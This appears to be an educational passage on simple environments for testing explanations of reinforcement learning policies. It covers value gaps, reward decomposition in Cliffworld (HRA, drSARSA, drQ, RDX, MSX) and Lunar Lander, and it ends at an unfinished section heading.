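# Simple environments for testing explanations of reinforcement learning policies

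## Policies, values and what a test environment is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a maze, a hand of blackjack or a simulated spacecraft. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, but is not shown the right action. Training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The result is a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. In many modern systems the policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, and a person can inspect every weight and still not know why the agent chose a particular action.

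Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give the reasons for an agent's decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. Explanations are harder to check than to propose, because nobody has a true account of a large network's decisions to compare them with. Researchers therefore do much of the checking in testbeds, which are environments they choose or build so that they can compare an explanation with what the agent does.

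### States, rewards and Q-values

A state contains everything the agent needs to know to choose an action. In a maze, it may be the agent's position, and in a video game, it may be the pixels on the screen. In each state, the agent picks one of the available actions, receives a reward and moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

Most agents aim at a discounted total of future rewards. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

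r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count for almost as much as near ones. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: later rewards are less certain, and in a task that never ends the undiscounted sum could be infinite.

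The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted future reward expected from taking that action and then following the policy. The value gap is the difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state. An agent that has learned its Q-values can act by greedy choice, which means taking the action with the highest Q-value.

During training, an agent that always acts greedily, choosing the action it currently rates highest, may never discover a better one, so it also explores. In a common scheme called epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent acts at random with probability epsilon and greedily otherwise. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained a game-playing agent this way and lowered epsilon from 0.9 to 0.1 during training.

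Q-learning is the textbook method for learning Q-values. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the new state.

### A corridor with three cells

A simple environment has three cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 1, at the left-hand end, and can move left or right. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other moves give a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is.

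Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. In cell 2, moving right has a Q-value of 10 because the agent gets the prize immediately. In cell 1, moving right gives no immediate reward but leads to cell 2, which is worth 10, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Bumping the wall also gives no reward and leaves the agent in cell 1, which is worth 9, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The value gap in cell 1 is therefore 9 − 8.1 = 0.9.

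| Discount factor | Move right from cell 1 | Bump the wall | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.801 | 0.099 |

Walking into a wall is clearly worse than the correct action, but at a discount factor of 0.99 its value is within one per cent of the correct action's. The two values would look the same on a colour scale from 0 to 10.

Bumping into the wall has such a high Q-value because the Q-value assumes the agent does it only once. An agent that bumped into the wall every time would earn nothing. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, point out that the Q-value of an inferior action describes an odd behaviour, in which the agent takes that action once and then always acts optimally, even if it returns to the same state.

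A small gap in value between two actions can still lead to a large loss if the agent keeps choosing the wrong one. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a small gap makes the agent more likely to confuse the actions but also means that the wrong choice reduces the return only slightly, which is correct for a single mistake. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that the gap measures the loss from departing from the best action just once, and so is a poor guide to the difference between two whole policies. In the corridor, if the agent's estimates are off by slightly more than 0.099 in the wrong direction, greedy choice sends it into the wall at every step. Bellemare and colleagues propose changing the learning rule so that, when an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent must take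 that action again. Under this rule, bumping into the wall in cell 1 is worth 0 and the gap grows to 9, while moving right remains the best action.

The designer often chooses the discount factor rather than taking it from the task, and so partly determines the size of the gaps. Lowering the factor doesn't always make the gaps easier to read, because it can make them very unequal from one state to another. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied a chain of 50 states, much like a long corridor, where agents with approximate Q-values learned badly at low discount factors. Multiplying all rewards by 100, and with them all the gaps, hardly changed performance. The researchers therefore proposed that low discount factors hurt learning by making the gaps unequal, rather than by making them small.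 In a long corridor with a prize of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, the gap between right and left is 7.5 next to the prize and less than 0.015 ten steps away. With a factor of 0.99, the same two gaps are about 0.20 and 0.18. A single colour scale would not show the full range of gaps clearly at 0.5, and every gap would look faint at 0.99.

### Arrows, heat maps and numbers

The simplest way to show a policy in a grid is to draw an arrow in each cell. Santana draws thicker arrows for actions that the policy chooses more often. Arrows show what the agent does, but not whether another action was almost as good.

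Values have to be shown as numbers or colours. A common picture has a number in each cell for the reward the agent can expect from there on, or shades each cell by that number to make a heat map. The map shows which cells are good to be in, but a reader can only infer the difference between two actions from the neighbouring cells. Printing a Q-value for every action in the state shows that difference directly.

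None of these displays shows where a value comes from. Santana works through a five-by-five grid, adapted from a standard textbook, in which the agent moves at random and loses 1 whenever it runs into the edge. Any action in one special cell gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a distant cell. Any action in another gives 5 and moves it somewhere else. The first cell is worth less than 10 because its jump ends near the edge, where penalties are likely. The second is worth more than 5 because its jump ends where the agent has a fair chance of reaching a special cell again. A reader can work this out from the rules, but not from the printed values alone.

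Two different plans can have the same value. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) describe a small branching environment in which the agent first goes up or down and then makes one more move. On either branch, the better second move gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. The start is therefore worth 2 on either plan, so its value doesn't show which branch the agent plans to take. A Q-value, they write, measures how good an action is "without explicitly capturing how or why such a conclusion is reached". They conclude that a method that uses only the finished Q-values cannot in general recover the future the agent expected, and that this information has to come from the training process.

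Anderson and colleagues raise a related complaint that comparing two Q-values shows a person how much the agent prefers one action, but not the benefits and drawbacks behind that preference. One remedy is to split each Q-value into named rewards.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global explanation accounts for the whole policy. The numbers 9 and 8.1 for cell 1 are a very limited local explanation. "The agent always takes the shortest path to the prize" is a global one. Saulières adds a middle level, which explains a particular sequence of actions.

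Local explanations answer different questions. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) distinguishes why the agent chose an action from why it preferred that action to another. A contrastive explanation answers the second question, and the value gap is a natural basis for one because it also compares two actions in the same state. A counterfactual explanation describes how the state would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise.

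A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of the input to which the agent's output is most sensitive. One way to make such a map is by perturbation. Anderson and colleagues changed one property of an object at a time, for instance by turning a friendly fort into an enemy one, ran the network on the original and altered states, and subtracted the outputs. The larger the difference, the brighter the object in the map. The map shows where the agent is sensitive but not why, so viewers have to guess the reason. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) regards saliency maps as insufficient on their own because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective.

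### Is it faithful, and does it help?

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that the field has no agreed definition of explainability or way of evaluating it. Two separate tests still recur in the literature.

One question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the agent computes. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. Suppose the corridor agent starts with every Q-value at zero, moves each estimate halfway to its target at every update and walks straight to the prize three times. Its estimate for moving right from cell 1 is then 4.5, and a faithful display has to show that number even though the true value is 9.

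Explanations of a neural network are usually checked indirectly. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A bigger fall counts as higher faithfulness. This shows that the marked parts matter to the agent, but it cannot confirm an explanation of why. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests whether an evaluator who relies on the explanation can predict the agent's behaviour in states the evaluator has not seen. Its benchmark has 41 scenarios and scores fluency and relevance separately, so a false explanation gets no credit for faithfulness by being well written. The paper acknowledges that, because each explanation generates its own test questions, an explanation that claims little may face easier ones.

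The other test is whether the explanation helps a person do something. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers they examined, and they warn that people who believe an explanation is useful may be mistaken. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that studies involving people too often ask for opinions, and they propose tasks with right and wrong answers instead. Their example is a small grid world with farmers, soldiers and skeletons. A participant might see the Q-values of a soldier's actions in several scenes and then predict the soldier's move in a new one. Other tasks are to pick the soldier's goal from a list, or to find a change to the scene that would make the soldier act differently.

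*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a test of this practical kind. Someone had moved, removed or obstructed an object in the agent's world, and participants had to work out what had gone wrong. Those with explanations were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those without. The benefit varied, and when the missing object was not essential to the task, the figures were only 27.03% and 3.03%.

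An explanation can be faithful but unhelpful, like a full printout of a network's weights. Milani and colleagues warn of the opposite case, a plausible explanation that isn't based on the agent's decision process, which may raise people's trust without justifying it. An explanation's usefulness also depends on the task. The numbers 9.9 and 9.801 are enough to predict the corridor agent's next move perfectly, but they don't show what would make it turn round.

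### What a small environment offers

Both tests need something to check against, and small environments provide it easily. *ToyBox* (2018) notes that a computer can calculate the best policy directly in a simple grid world, but rarely in environments designed for human players. The calculation needs the rules of the environment and one equation for each state; for the corridor, it can be done by hand. Knowing the best policy lets an experimenter tell a bad explanation from a good explanation of a badly trained agent. Milani and colleagues ask for benchmarks with this sort of ground truth. For example, a method that claims to explain policies as decision trees should be tested on at least some tasks where the best policy can be written as a decision tree.

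Small environments also have rewards that a designer can list and name, such as a penalty for crashing or a bonus for landing, so an explanation can refer to them in words. They have few actions, so a display can show every Q-value and a participant can choose among all the options. By contrast, Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10²⁶ possible actions for the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. They add that different people notice different decisions in games of that size, which makes their answers hard to compare. They built a small game of their own so that every participant would face the same decision points, the moments in a study when participants predict or judge the agent's choice.

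Many researchers start from ready-made environments. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software library, includes Blackjack, Taxi, Cliff Walking and Frozen Lake, along with simple physics tasks such as Cartpole and Lunar Lander. *MDP Playground* (2019) gives experimenters more control by letting them vary each source of difficulty separately. These environments are convenient but far from real use, so success in them is only weak evidence of success in real applications.

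So far the agent has acted alone, and its rewards have depended only on its own choices and the fixed rules of the environment. With an opponent, a second decision-maker whose interests conflict with the agent's, the rewards also depend on the opponent's choices. Yau and colleagues note that the behaviour of other agents can change between training and testing.

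## Cliffworld: splitting a value into named rewards

Cliffworld is a grid-world in which an agent looks for treasure among cliffs. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) to test reward decomposition, which splits the reward, and so each Q-value, into named parts. They chose a grid small enough to solve exactly so that they could compare every part of an explanation with the correct value.

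Juozapaitis and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an agent that swerves in a racing game. It may be heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle, and we can't tell which from a single Q-value. Many reward functions already contain the missing information. For instance, researchers trained agents to play the video game Dota 2 on a reward that added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. The agent normally receives only the total, but reward decomposition also gives it the separate amounts.

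### The grid and its rewards

The agent moves north, east, south or west by one cell. A move off the edge of the grid has no effect. After each step, the agent receives a reward that depends on what is in its cell.

| Cell contents | Reward | Listed as ending the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | −10 | Yes |
| Monster | −20 in the text, −2 in a figure caption | Yes |
| Gold bars | +10 | No |
| Upper treasure | +1 | Yes |
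| Lower treasure | +15 | Yes |

The paper gives two different values for the monster. The best policy avoids the monster with either one, but anyone who rebuilt the grid would get very different monster values depending on which one they used.

According to the paper, the best policy is to go around a range of cliffs and along it to the lower treasure, avoiding the monster. This doesn't quite fit the listed rules, because if the agent could take the gold and carry on, it would do better to collect the gold before the treasure. Taking the gold must therefore have some consequence that the description leaves out. The paper refers to "the gold in the cliffs", so the agent may be unable to reach it and survive.

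The main results come from a version in which every move works as intended. Juozapaitis and colleagues report similar results with random errors added to the agent's movement.

### How the parts add up

In Cliffworld the reward has four parts: cliff, gold, monster and treasure. Both treasures count towards the same part. An agent that steps onto gold receives 10 for gold and 0 for the other three parts. The agent still tries to maximise the total.

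For each part c, the value Q_c(s, a) is the discounted total of that kind of reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The ordinary Q-value is the sum of these:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this for the more general case in which each part has a weight. The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Its one condition is that every part must be calculated for the same policy after the first action. If the treasure value is calculated for an agent that goes to the treasure and the gold value for an agent that goes to the gold, their sum may describe an impossible future.

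Researchers originally split rewards to make learning faster. Anderson and colleagues credit 2018 work by Erwig and others with using the split for explanation. Splitting has since become the usual way to explain an action by its rewards, and Saulières found it in eight of the ten papers of that kind in his survey.

### Three ways to learn the parts

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three learning methods. Each keeps a separate estimate for every reward part and, after each step, moves all of these estimates towards new targets:

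Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here r_c is the reward of type c that the agent just received, s′ is the new state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. The methods differ only in a′, the action whose value in the new state the update uses.

| Method | Action assumed in the new state | What each part ends up measuring |
|---|---|---|
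| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best action for that part alone | The value of pursuing that part and ignoring the others |
| Decomposed SARSA (drSARSA) | The action the agent really takes next, including random ones | The value of the exploring policy |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest sum over all parts | The value of the overall greedy policy |

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRA to speed up learning. One test used a ten-by-ten grid with five pieces of fruit in ten possible places. HRA treated each place as a separate part of the reward, so each part depended on only a few facts about the state. It clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network, which learns undivided Q-values, even though both used the same neural network.

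HRA is fast, but it breaks the condition that all parts must assume the same policy. Each part's estimate assumes that the agent will pursue only that part's reward from the next step on. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) traces the fault to the order of two operations. A correct update adds up the parts and then picks the best action, whereas HRA picks the best action for each part and then adds up the results. HRA's total is never lower than the correct update's, and it is higher wherever the parts favour different actions. HRA therefore overestimates the value of states where the agent must choose between rewards, which are also the states where people are likely to want an explanation.

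Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that the values HRA learns are "generally not consistent", so choosing actions greedily from them may not give the best policy. They also tried a version that calculates each part's values as if the agent moved at random afterwards, and it did better in the fruit task. These values add up correctly, but to the value of a random policy. Laroche and colleagues point out that such an agent becomes too cautious near danger, because its estimates include the chance of later random moves into that danger.

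SARSA, a standard relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. In the decomposed version, all parts share one policy, so their sum is correct, but that policy includes the random moves the agent makes to explore. Suppose a safe path runs beside a cliff and the agent picks one of its four moves at random one time in ten. At every cell beside the cliff, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the edge by accident. If the penalty for falling is 10, each of these cells lowers the cliff estimate by about 0.25. Researchers usually turn exploration off after training, so the finished agent never falls, but its explanation still includes the expected penalty for falling.

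Reducing exploration to almost nothing does not solve this problem, because an agent that rarely tries the inferior actions cannot learn accurate values for them. A contrastive explanation needs those values too.

Decomposed reward Q-learning avoids both problems. It adds up the parts, finds the action with the highest total in the new state, and uses that action to update every part. All parts then describe what the greedy agent would do. Juozapaitis and colleagues took this rule from earlier work on teams of learning agents and treated each reward part as a member of the team. Laroche and colleagues had recommended the same way of choosing the action, which they called empathic planning.

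### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's estimate of each part's value, Q_c(s, a), converges with probability one to the true value under the optimal policy. Their theorem needs the usual conditions for Q-learning. The agent must update every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

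The total is the easier half of the proof because it follows the ordinary Q-learning rule, which existing proofs cover. The parts are harder because the standard argument needs updates that steadily shrink the distance to the correct answer, and the updates of a single part do not seem to do this early in training. The greedy action depends on all the parts together, so a change in the gold estimate can suddenly alter the target for the treasure estimate. The researchers showed that each part's updates do steadily shrink the distance after a finite number of updates, and that the estimates then settle on the correct values.

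The theorem applies only to agents that store their values in a table. It doesn't guarantee how accurate the parts are when training stops. Two equally good policies have the same total values but may collect different rewards, so a correct set of parts explains only one of the optimal policies.

For larger environments, Juozapaitis and colleagues built a neural network version called drDQN. It has an output for each reward part and uses the same rule for choosing the next action, but has no proof of convergence.

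### Reward difference explanations

A reward difference explanation, or RDX, is the value gap between two actions shown separately for each reward part. For actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the difference for part c is

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. The differences add up to the ordinary difference in value between the two actions. The usual display is a bar chart with one bar for each part.

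*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, where the player earns rewards by hitting a gopher and by filling holes in the ground. In one state the agent moved left instead of moving left and firing. Lu and colleagues calculated the difference in value between the two actions as +0.396 for the gopher and −0.047 for the ground, a total of 0.349. The agent therefore gives up a little ground reward for a much larger gopher reward, a trade-off that the total alone would not have shown.

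### Minimal sufficient explanations

A bar chart becomes hard to read when the reward has many parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined the minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, which keeps the fewest reward parts that still account for the agent's preference. It has a positive half, MSX+, and a negative half, MSX−.

Suppose an agent prefers action a₁ to a₂ with the following invented differences.

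| Reward part | Difference | Place in the MSX |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure | +6 | MSX+ |
| Cliff | +5 | MSX+ |
| Monster | +1 | Left out |
| Gold | −8 | MSX− |

The value gap is 6 + 5 + 1 − 8 = 4. To find the MSX, we start with the disadvantage of a₁, which is the combined size of all the negative differences:

d = Σ |Δ_c| over all parts with Δ_c < 0

In the example, d is 8. MSX+ is the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum is greater than d. A program can find it by adding the positive reasons from the largest down until they exceed d. Treasure alone contributes 6, which is too little. Treasure and cliff together contribute 11, so MSX+ is {treasure, cliff}.

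The negative half shows why all the reasons in MSX+ are necessary. It uses the just-insufficient advantage v, which is the sum of MSX+ without its smallest member:

v = Σ Δ_c over MSX+ − the smallest Δ_c in MSX+

Here v is 11 − 5 = 6. MSX− is the smallest set of negative reasons whose combined size is greater than v. The gold difference has a size of 8, so MSX− is {gold}. The agent prefers a₁ because of the treasure and the cliff, and the treasure alone would not have made up for the lost gold.

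The MSX does not rank reasons by importance. If the gold difference were −5 instead of −8, treasure alone would be enough and the explanation would leave out the cliff, even though the cliff difference would still be +5. The result also depends on how the designer divides the reward. If the treasure difference of +6 came from two separately named treasures at +3 each, the sum would exceed 8 only with both treasures and the cliff, so MSX+ would have three members instead of two.

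If every difference is positive, a₁ is better in all respects, and Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both halves of the MSX are empty. Their formula needs a small exception for this case, because it requires reasons that add up to more than zero, and an empty set adds up to zero.

### An earlier version for advising students

The idea of a smallest sufficient set of reasons is ten years older than Cliffworld. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) applied it to two systems that recommend actions using a known model of the environment. One advised students on which courses to take, and the other prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands.

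Their method splits the value of an action into terms, each of which is a reward multiplied by the number of times the agent can expect to receive it. The explanation includes the fewest terms needed to prove that the recommended action is better than every alternative. The method assumes the lowest possible reward for the terms it leaves out. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the agent's estimates of the disadvantages, and compare only two actions at a time. They note that the older definition is stricter and so gives longer explanations.

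Khan and colleagues' explanations were still short. Those for the handwashing system could have up to 19 terms, but never needed more than six in 382 randomly generated states. Those for the course adviser could have up to four, but needed only one in 134 states and two in the other 48. They tended to need two terms when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. The second-best action was worth 81% of the best on average in the states that needed two terms, compared with 46% in those that needed one.

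Khan and colleagues also tested the course adviser on 37 computer science students. Each student saw three explanations from the system and two from human advisers. In 59% of cases, students could understand the system's explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it gave them extra information that helped them decide. They initially disagreed with 26 of the system's 111 recommendations, and the explanations changed their minds in nine of those cases. Most found the human advisers easier to understand. These results depend largely on the students' own opinions, and a change of mind doesn't show that the new decision was better.

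Students repeatedly asked why the recommended course was better than the one they preferred. Khan and colleagues extended the system to answer this question by showing the same terms for both courses, a comparison close to an RDX.

### Checking the parts against exact values

In Cliffworld, Juozapaitis and colleagues could check whether the learned parts were correct. They trained neural network versions of all three methods with a discount factor of 0.99 and lowered the rate of random exploration from 0.9 to 0.1. At intervals during training, they calculated the exact value of every part under the agent's current greedy policy, then measured the average difference between these values and the agent's estimates.

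An agent with a poor policy can still score well on this comparison if its numbers correctly describe where the policy leads. The researchers measured performance on the task separately by running ten test games at each stage and averaging over five training runs.

| Method | Learned the best policy | Final error in the parts |
|---|---|---|
| drDQN | Yes | Nearly zero |
| Neural network version of drSARSA | Yes | Nearly zero |
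| HRA | No | Large |

In the drDQN experiment, each network was linear and received only the agent's position, with a separate input for every cell. Van Seijen and colleagues note, about their own fruit grid, that a linear network with inputs like these is equivalent to a table. The result therefore supports the learning rule under conditions close to those of the theorem, but gives little evidence about networks that learn from images.

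The drSARSA result is harder to reconcile with the paper's argument. Juozapaitis and colleagues reject the method because its values include the effects of exploration, yet in Cliffworld its error was close to zero and its explanations looked much like those of drDQN. Their objection is correct in principle, but the effect may have been small here, or averaging over all cells, actions and parts may have hidden larger errors beside the cliffs.

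### Why HRA walks into a wall

HRA's failure was clearest in cell (3,4), directly below the treasure. The correct action there is to move up, but HRA moved right, hit the wall and stayed in the same cell until the episode ended.

Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the mistake by comparing the three methods' Q-value components for every action in that cell. HRA's treasure estimates were similar to those of the other methods, but it added a gold reward to each of the three actions that did not end the episode. Moving up takes the treasure and ends the episode, so it earns no gold. After hitting the wall, the agent could still go to either the treasure or the gold. HRA counts both rewards, although the best policy would collect only the treasure.

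As an example, we can assume that the gold is five moves away. This distance is invented, but the rewards of 15 for the treasure and 10 for the gold, and the discount factor of 0.99, are from the experiment. Moving up gives 15 for the treasure immediately. Hitting the wall delays both rewards by one step, so the treasure value is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, and the cell's gold estimate of 10 × 0.99⁴ = 9.61 drops to 0.99 × 9.61 = 9.51.

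| Action in cell (3,4) | Treasure in HRA | Gold in HRA | Sum in HRA | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the treasure | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.85 | 9.51 | 24.36 | 14.85 |
| One step towards the gold | 14.70 | 9.61 | 24.31 | 14.70 |

HRA therefore rates the wall 9.36 above the treasure, when it should be 0.15 below. With these rewards, HRA would still rate the wall above the treasure even if the gold were 417 moves away.

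The last row shows why the agent doesn't move towards the gold. A step in that direction raises the gold estimate by about 0.10, but lowers the treasure estimate by about 0.15 because it takes the agent further from the treasure. The agent never collects either reward because it stays by the wall, where both are within easy reach.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. In their example, the agent can take either of two rewards, r₁ or r₂, in one step, which ends the episode. HRA values staying still at γr₁ + γr₂, because it expects to collect both rewards on the next step. The agent stays still whenever this value is more than either reward alone. For rewards of 15 and 10, that happens at any discount factor above 0.6. Occasional random moves don't solve the problem, because the agent clearly prefers staying still and is not just undecided between two equal options.

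In the corridor of the previous section, hitting the wall also had almost the same value as the correct move, but the two actions were ranked correctly. The correct RDX in cell (3,4) shows a similarly small difference, with one bar of 0.15 in favour of moving up, for the treasure, and nothing for the other parts. A reader could easily overlook that bar on a chart scaled to a reward of 15.

HRA's explanation is faithful in one sense, because the false gold value does make the agent choose the wall, but it is misleading as a prediction because the agent will never collect that gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that only the separate parts fully reveal the inconsistency. In a solved grid, a researcher could also notice that the total of 24.36 was too high, but the parts show that the error is in the gold estimate. This is especially useful in environments where nobody knows the correct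 total.

HRA remained in use after these results. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) trained its agents with HRA and checked, in a driving environment, that they learned about as well as agents with an undivided reward. That check does not show that the individual parts are accurate. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* instead defines the best action by the sum of all the parts, as drQ does.

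### Naming the parts and finding their causes

To use reward decomposition, someone must divide the reward into meaningful parts before training. This is easy in Cliffworld, where each kind of object has its own reward, but harder when the reward is a single score or its parts have no obvious names. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that a reward can be split in infinitely many ways into parts that add up correctly. Most of these splits would mean nothing to a reader.

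The Cliffworld study also had no participants. The researchers used the explanations to find faults in their own agents, and said they aimed to show the method's value to experts. They did the same with a simulated lunar lander. Anderson and colleagues, by contrast, showed reward bars to non-experts. The Cliffworld results show that the numbers can be correct and that the method's inventors could learn from them. The study didn't test whether other experts would find the same faults.

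Later researchers have tried to reduce the designer's work. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a method for an agent to learn to split its own reward into parts, each of which it can collect without also collecting another. The paper reports meaningful splits in several environments. A person still has to work out what each learned part stands for before using it in an explanation.

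*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a large language model to split the reward. The model receives the reward function's code and a short description of the system, then writes a new function that returns each part separately, along with a list of names. A designer can test whether the parts add up to the original reward, but this does not show that the names are suitable.

Other work looks for the causes of each reward. An RDX can show that the agent moved because of the gopher, but not which features of the screen affected the gopher estimate. Lu and colleagues train a neural network to pick out a small set of features for each reward part. These features must be enough to predict that reward, leave out irrelevant details, and overlap as little as possible with the features for other rewards. The method can in principle work without named rewards, but the researchers report results on learning to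 act only with reward parts known in advance, because learning the parts and the policy together may be unstable.

A value can also be split by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) predicts the reward at each future step and compares two actions step by step. In the Atari game Seaquest, firing brought a reward sooner than waiting did, and the predictions after both rewards were the same. An RDX would put both rewards under the same name and could show almost no difference between the actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the approach to predict when particular events will happen, and describes it as compatible with splitting by reward type.

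*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses the RDX and MSX outside games, to explain how agents choose settings for compressing extended-reality video. Such systems have no exact solution to check against, so the accuracy of the bars depends on the learning method that produced them.

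## Lunar Lander and Cart Pole: explaining a choice by its predicted consequences

Lunar Lander and Cart Pole are small physics simulations in which an agent controls a moving object. Their states include continuous quantities such as speed and angle, so researchers can't do what they did in Cliffworld, which was to list every state and solve the task exactly. Lunar Lander's reward divides naturally into several parts, but Cart Pole gives the same undivided reward at every step, so an explanation has to refer to other consequences of an action, such as where the cart will end up.

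### The two tasks

In Lunar Lander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation page for the standard version, lists eight numbers in the state. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart to balance a freely swinging pole on top of it.

| | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| State | Horizontal and vertical position and speed, tilt, rotation speed, ground contact for each leg | Cart position and speed, pole angle and rotation speed |
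| Actions | Fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing | Push left or right |
| Reward | +100 for a safe landing, −100 for a crash, fuel costs, shaping rewards | +1 at every step |
| End of an episode | Landing, crashing or leaving the view | The pole tilts too far, the cart leaves the track, or 500 steps pass |

The lander's fuel never runs out, but using it reduces the reward. In lecture slides on the task, Dracopoulos (2025) gives a penalty of 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires.

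An untrained agent that fires its engines at random rarely lands, so it would learn very little from a reward given only for landing. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which speed up learning by rewarding progress along the way. In Lunar Lander, these encourage the agent to approach the pad, slow down, stay upright and touch the ground with its legs.

Shaping makes up at least half the score of any episode that Dracopoulos counts as a solution. Such an episode must score at least 200 points, but a safe landing earns only 100 and fuel penalties can only lower the score.

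### What the reward parts showed in Lunar Lander

The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the task for agents with several objectives, returns the reward in four parts: landing or crashing, shaping, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the reward more finely, into eight parts, by separating landing from crashing and splitting the shaping reward into tilt, leg contact, distance from the pad and velocity. They trained the same three kinds of agent as in Cliffworld. Two learned to land consistently, while the policy of the third, HRA, kept getting worse.

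In the two successful agents, the shaping rewards accounted for almost every preference. In one state near the pad, the agent preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation for this preference contained only the shaping rewards for velocity and distance from the pad, although the researchers had expected crash prevention to matter most. They report that the same was generally true at other decision points but give no count. This reliance on shaping matters to designers because they want safe landings and use shaping only to achieve them.

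The value gap allows for only one departure from the policy, so an agent that can make up for a missed burn on the next step will land safely either way, and its crash bar will be close to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent had failed to learn about crashing.

HRA learned to crash, either by rising out of the view or by toppling over. When the researchers compared doing nothing with firing the main engine shortly before a crash, doing nothing had the advantage in fuel, velocity and tilt. They concluded that HRA crashed early to avoid further penalties. HRA's update rule may explain this behavior. It values each part of the reward as if the agent would pursue only that part from the next step on, so the estimated crash penalty can stay near zero as long as the agent could still avoid the crash later. The penalty for firing the engine applies immediately, so the agent keeps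 putting off the burn.

The separate values also exposed a fault in training. HRA had learned huge positive values for some penalties, including the one for velocity, although penalties can't add up to a gain. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to Adam, a common algorithm that adapts the size of its steps as it adjusts a network's weights. Early in training, these steps could push an estimate slightly above zero, and later updates amplified the error because their targets included that estimate. The error would have been hard to see in an undivided Q-value, where losses in other parts can mask a false gain. The researchers report no comparison with another optimiser, so it's unclear how much of the error came from Adam and how much from HRA.

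*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later reported a milder version of the problem in a different kind of agent. Once the agent had learned to land, its crash values drifted above and below zero. The researchers capped the training target at zero and penalised positive predictions. This kept the crash values negative and made them easier to read, but did not affect how well the agent learned. The paper's list of parts that can never be positive includes crashes and fuel but not velocity. A velocity value can be positive if the simulator rewards slowing down, but not if it penalises speed itself.

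### The embedded self-prediction model

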